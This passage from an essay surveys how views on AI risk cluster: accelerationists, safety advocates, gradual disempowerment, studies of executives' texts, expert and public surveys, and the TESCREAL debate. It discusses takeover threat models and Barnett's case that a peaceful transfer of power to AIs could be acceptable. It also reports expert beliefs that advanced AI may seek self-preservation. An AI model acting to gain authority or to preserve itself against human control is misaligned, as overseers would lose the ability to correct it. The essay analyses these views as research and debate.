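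Effective accelerationists can point out that the attack did fairly little damage and that companies reacted quickly. The banks tightened their controls without waiting for a new law, and OpenAI's search for weaknesses exposed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's maintainers have fixed the flaw. Trump isn't known to hold Beff's theory of the universe, but he draws much the same practical conclusion. He thinks fears of AI are overblown and says the United States won't be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. The example of the banks helps this side less than it seems to, because banks already answer to regulators and to customers who can sue them. An AI company testing an unreleased model may not have such strong reasons to be careful.

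Zvi Mowshowitz, writing from the safety side, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not accept that careful engineering will be enough for much more capable ones. Techno-modernists hope it will be. Events in 2026 could not confirm this, because the agents were still weak enough that people could fix the problems they caused.

The incidents give techno-modernists a reason to apply their conditions earlier. A gradual release to customers wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the model involved wasn't available to customers. Conditions on deployment also have to cover testing and use inside the company. According to Mynavi News, Amodei has asked for laws of this kind, which would require a company to assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, and to publicly report serious incidents.

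### Gradual disempowerment

All five conditions apply to one agent or one company at a time, so they could miss a danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and five colleagues. The paper argues that people could lose control of their future through many separate decisions to let AI do what it does better or more cheaply, even if no AI ever rebelled or escaped.

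The argument is that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. People can therefore bargain by threatening to withhold what an institution needs. If AI comes to supply the labour, the tax revenue and the culture, institutions can neglect people without suffering for it. The changes also reinforce one another. A company that earns more from automation can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on such companies has less reason to restrain them.

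In the insurance example, a thousand companies could each install an agent that gains $23 per task and passes every independent check. None of their accounts would include the loss of bargaining power, because no single agent causes a noticeable amount of it. The German foresters' accounts had a similar gap.

Similarly, companies' decisions to use AI agents can together become irreversible, even if each was reversible when it was made. One company can stop using agents and rehire its staff. But if every company has used agents for twenty years, the staff may no longer know how to do the work, and a company that went back to people would lose to competitors that didn't.

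Drago compares the result to the resource curse. Governments that live off oil often invest little in their people, because the revenue doesn't depend on them. Barnett and his co-founders answer that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale, and they cite Qatar as a state that shares its wealth. Drago thinks Qatar is an exception. He also quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that human wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Barnett expects most people to live well anyway, on investments, welfare and charity, but he has conceded that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. He would object if AIs seized power by force, but he thinks a peaceful and voluntary transfer would probably be good, or at least not bad.

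That claim depends heavily on what counts as "voluntary". A person who hands a job over to an AI agent because every competitor has done so agrees to it, but with little real choice. The same is true of a voter whose government no longer needs her taxes.

The comparison with oil also has limits. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remained one, so institutions that are already strong enough can survive when they no longer depend on their people. And people will still have some bargaining power if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that more of their work will consist of controlling AI. The healthy employment figures of 2026 do little to settle whether this is right, because Kulveit's theory also predicts that early automation will look harmless.

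People inside the AI companies disagree about how much control humans should eventually give AI. Axios reported in November that some Anthropic employees had come to expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei disputed the Axios reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety and human abilities improve. They argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system.

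OpenAI suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Such limits would track a model's capability, but disempowerment depends more on how much authority people give it. A fairly ordinary model could decide who gets a loan, a visa or a hospital bed in a hundred countries without coming near any limit on intelligence.

A techno-modernist would therefore need a further condition that covers many deployments together. A possible model is the banks' plans, reported by Reuters, to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. A government could require the same of hospitals, courts and tax offices, and have each work without its agents for a few days every year. That would be expensive and probably unpopular, but it would show whether people could still do the work while there was still time to retrain them if they couldn't.

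## Do people's views on AI really come in these packages?

Techno-modernists, effective accelerationists and people focused on safety each seem to pair a general outlook on technology with a particular view of AI. If these packages are real, someone's views on vaccines or nuclear power should help predict their views on AI risk. This doesn't help much with Yudkowsky and Andreessen, two of the best-known opponents in the debate. Both are enthusiastic about most technology, but they disagree very sharply about AI.

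Researchers have looked for packages of views on AI by studying what prominent people write and by surveying larger groups. None of these studies asked people about the four techno-modernist claims together, so their evidence on techno-modernism is indirect.

### One manifesto per camp

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare three texts: Andreessen's manifesto, a statement by MIRI called *The Problem*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. DAIR represents critical AI scholars, who care most about harms that AI already does, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. Oldenburg and Papyshev put the same four questions to each text, and found roughly these answers:

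| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future hoped for | Humanity survives | Abundance and expansion | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Main fault of the present | AI laboratories don't take the danger seriously | Regulators and pessimists hold builders back | Too few people hold the power and money |
| Role of science | May pass out of human hands | Solves every material problem | Depends on who controls it |
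| What people can still do | Halt development by international agreement | Let markets and builders get on with it | Organise, and refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three texts deterministic because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its author's remedy. This is too broad a use of the word, since a doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist. But Oldenburg and Papyshev are right that each text allows for very few remedies, whereas a techno-modernist expects to need many.

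The comparison can't show how common the packages are. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text per group and sorted the groups by how they assess AI's risks, so the sample left out people with mixed views. They present the result as a snapshot and leave a fuller classification to others. Manifestos may also be more consistent than most people's views. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that candidates for Congress held much more consistent opinions across issues than ordinary voters did.

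### Seven executives

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven executives and investors. He started with 19 people who run or finance leading AI companies and kept those who had written most about AI and society. He then marked the sentences that expressed or contradicted what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Each marked sentence earns one or two points. If a text has *P* points for the doctrine and *A* points against it per thousand words, then

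adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*).

A balance of 0 means that the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means that it is evenly split.

The executives differed a great deal. Andreessen's manifesto strongly supported the doctrine and acknowledged no concerns, while a 2023 speech by Amodei leaned heavily the other way. Pérez-Urbina also found a type of text he calls Benign Techno-Optimism. His examples are Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. These texts promise enormous benefits from AI but say that people have to steer it through values, governance and institutions. This is very close to the techno-modernist outlook. Pérez-Urbina is wary of such language because a company could use it to remain in charge of its own oversight.

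Pérez-Urbina's results over time count against the idea that views come in fixed packages. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, leaned slightly against the doctrine in 2020, when he argued for regulating AI, and strongly towards it in 2025. The investor Vinod Khosla moved similarly between 2017 and 2024, and Sam Altman shifted a good deal within about two months. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. But two texts per person are very few, and Pérez-Urbina notes that people write differently for different audiences. Pichai's earlier piece, for example, appeared in the *Financial Times* and his later one on Google's own blog.

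The scoring also builds in a judgment that a techno-modernist would reject. Suppose a thousand-word essay about AI has five sentences proposing technical safeguards, three proposing laws, and no other sentences that score. Each of these sentences earns two points, so *P* is 10 and *A* is 6. The essay's adherence is 4 and its balance is 0.375, so it is scored as leaning towards techno-supremacy, although a techno-modernist could have written all of it. Pérez-Urbina reports that 13 of the 14 texts acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. A study of language can't determine whether that is a trick, because the answer depends on whether the fix works.

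### More than two camps

A 2023 forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, sorts the debate into three positions. "Doomers" fear extinction, "boosters" fear missing the benefits, and "realists" fear what powerful people will do with AI. Any two can unite against the third. For example, doomers and realists agree that boosters play down the risks, while doomers and boosters agree that human-level AI may be near. Readers objected that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, worries about both extinction and the abuse of power, and that the post omits the heads of the main AI companies, who are building AI even though they call it dangerous.

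Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, mainly criticise the habit of dividing people who want responsible AI into an "ethics" camp, concerned with present harms, and an "alignment" camp, concerned with future catastrophe. They list nine questions on which people disagree, including whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether people can influence where technology goes, and whether it is dangerous to let anyone download and modify powerful models. Even if each question had only two answers, there would be 512 possible combinations.

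That doesn't show that people hold many of the combinations. American politics covers dozens of separate issues, yet many voters take their party's side on nearly all of them. Bristow and her co-authors argue their case without measurements, and they accept that answers to the nine questions may correlate with the two camps. They worry that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling. If everyone who fears extinction belongs to one social group, the other side will have nobody it trusts to vouch for the concern.

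### What AI researchers believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that AI experts' views fell into something like two packages. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

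Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. People who wanted human-level AI soon rated the statement that AI can always be switched off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among people who never wanted human-level AI built.

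The clusters may be quite loose, however. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. For two yes-or-no questions that each split people evenly, a correlation of 0.25 means that someone who agrees with one has a 62.5% chance of agreeing with the other, instead of 50%. Some of his links are stronger than this, but many people still agreed with beliefs from both clusters. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

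Neither cluster is techno-modernist, because the nine statements are about AI, not technology in general. A person could accept the four techno-modernist claims and see AI as either a tool or an agent.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek resources. He suggests that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may help, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a fellowship programme on AI safety, so they had chosen the subject before the survey. Their average scores on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

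To test for cause, Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings, three of them warnings about technology, and asked for their views again afterwards. This is the right kind of test, but with fewer than 30 people per reading, it could be expected to detect only a large effect.

The AI Impacts survey is much larger. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey's organisers invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. One question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers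 put the chance at 10% or more.

The previous round, in 2023, shows that hope and fear often go together. 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so about a third of all respondents were both optimistic and seriously worried. A techno-modernist would need to hold both views, though the question was only about AI.

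The survey also gives reasons to doubt that researchers work out their answers from a settled worldview. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than people. It defines full automation of labour as the point when somebody could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But researchers put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and on full automation by 2098. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, answers about catastrophe may not be very stable either.

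A low response rate makes the numbers even less certain. In the survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but the true share would be about 34% if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, and about 68% if they were half as likely. The organisers checked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to reply. Portfolio adds that the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey found its participants.

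The survey was also more than 18 months out of date when it appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result concerns policy as well as fear, but it too gives little evidence of what the researchers think of technology in general.

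### What the public believes

Ordinary people also combine views that the camps keep apart. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. If chatbot users were as fearful as respondents overall, at least 38% of them held both views.

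People can find a chatbot helpful and still fear AI's risks, just as they can like a car and fear traffic accidents. But finding a chatbot helpful is an opinion about a product, and a person could hold it while thinking that technology has mostly made life worse.

Polls on policy have a different problem, which is that one answer can cover very different views. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down. That 83% would include both somebody who wants companies to label AI-generated pictures and somebody who wants to shut down every AI laboratory. In the same survey, 65% said American companies should pace AI development even if China doesn't agree to do the same. That result is more informative because the question included one of the main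 objections to going slower.

To measure techno-modernism, pollsters would have to ask the same people whether technology has improved life, whether they expect it to keep doing so, and whether they want AI slowed down, and then report how the answers overlap. These polls don't do that, so strong support for slowing AI could come from people who love technology but make an exception for AI, people who dislike technology in general, or both.

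### The TESCREAL dispute

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that accelerationists and safety advocates are much closer than they look. They place both in one family of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials of its members:

- transhumanism, which wants to enhance people with technology;
- extropianism and cosmism, which hope that new kinds of minds will spread through space;
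- singularitarianism, which expects superintelligence fairly soon;
- rationalism, meaning the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better;
- effective altruism; and
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace this family back to twentieth-century eugenics, and think that it drives the race to build human-level AI.

The two camps share some history. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A movement meant to prevent a disaster may therefore have helped bring the danger closer.

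In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan concedes much of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other because they agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, though a medieval peasant would notice that they all believe in elections.

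Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Torres also fears that people who imagine a future paradise will think it justifies harming people now. Brennan replies that disturbing thought experiments are common in moral philosophy and that few people act on them. Large funders who care about the far future also give money to help people alive today. According to Brennan, Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, such as whether AI might cause extinction within 30 years, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

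Brennan is right about the bundling but goes too far in dismissing philosophy. Two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about a delay if only one of them counted future people, as the earlier calculation of the losses from a year's delay showed. Philosophy matters less when someone thinks the danger is very large, because protecting people alive today is then enough to justify a delay.

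If Gebru and Torres are right, it is harder to predict people's views on AI risk from their general outlook. An ideology that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share can't explain why one wants to stop AI and the other wants to speed it up. It may explain why both think AI matters more than nearly anything else, which many critical scholars deny. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of TESCREAL are unsure how many AI developers believe in it.

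### Money, employers and parties

Financial interest can't predict whether a person will say that AI is safe or that it could kill everyone, because it can explain either statement. This is a problem for the cynical view that people's opinions on AI follow their interests and the philosophy comes afterwards. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so it would gain from light regulation. But Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which warnings of extinction also benefit AI companies. The warnings make the products sound powerful, attract staff and investors, and may lead to regulatory capture.

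A better test is to compare people with similar interests but different views. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell much the same product to much the same customers. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

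This is one man's account, and he had fallen out with both companies. If it is accurate, money doesn't explain the difference in attitude. Recruitment might, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and probably attracted people who shared their worries. But both companies still raced, so competition may have more influence on what companies do than on what their staff believe. Coxon also said that executives spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private, so studies of published texts may partly measure what employers allow people to say.

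Field's survey offers a little evidence about employers. On whether people overstate the catastrophic risks, experts in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. With fewer than 20 people from industry, that gap could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers averaged much lower, at 1.57, but people generally become safety researchers because they are worried. People with no stake in AI companies also disagree with each other. When a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at a Gothenburg university, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, or that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

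Political party has so far been a rather poor predictor of fears about AI, at least in the United States. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against building superintelligence.

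Party seems to matter more among investors and executives, but their views on AI may have shaped their politics, since the best-known effective accelerationists took up their cause before they moved towards Trump. Pérez-Urbina suggests that Trump's election, competition with China and the rush of investment all encouraged executives to write more enthusiastically about AI. All three happened at around the same time, and a sample of seven people is far too small to separate their effects.

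Parties could still create new packages. Around 1990, Republicans and Democrats held fairly similar views about environmental spending, but they moved far apart over the following decades as party leaders took opposing sides and many voters followed. If the same happens with AI, a voter's opinion of superintelligence may become easy to predict, but it will reflect which politicians the voter trusts more than what the voter thinks of technology.
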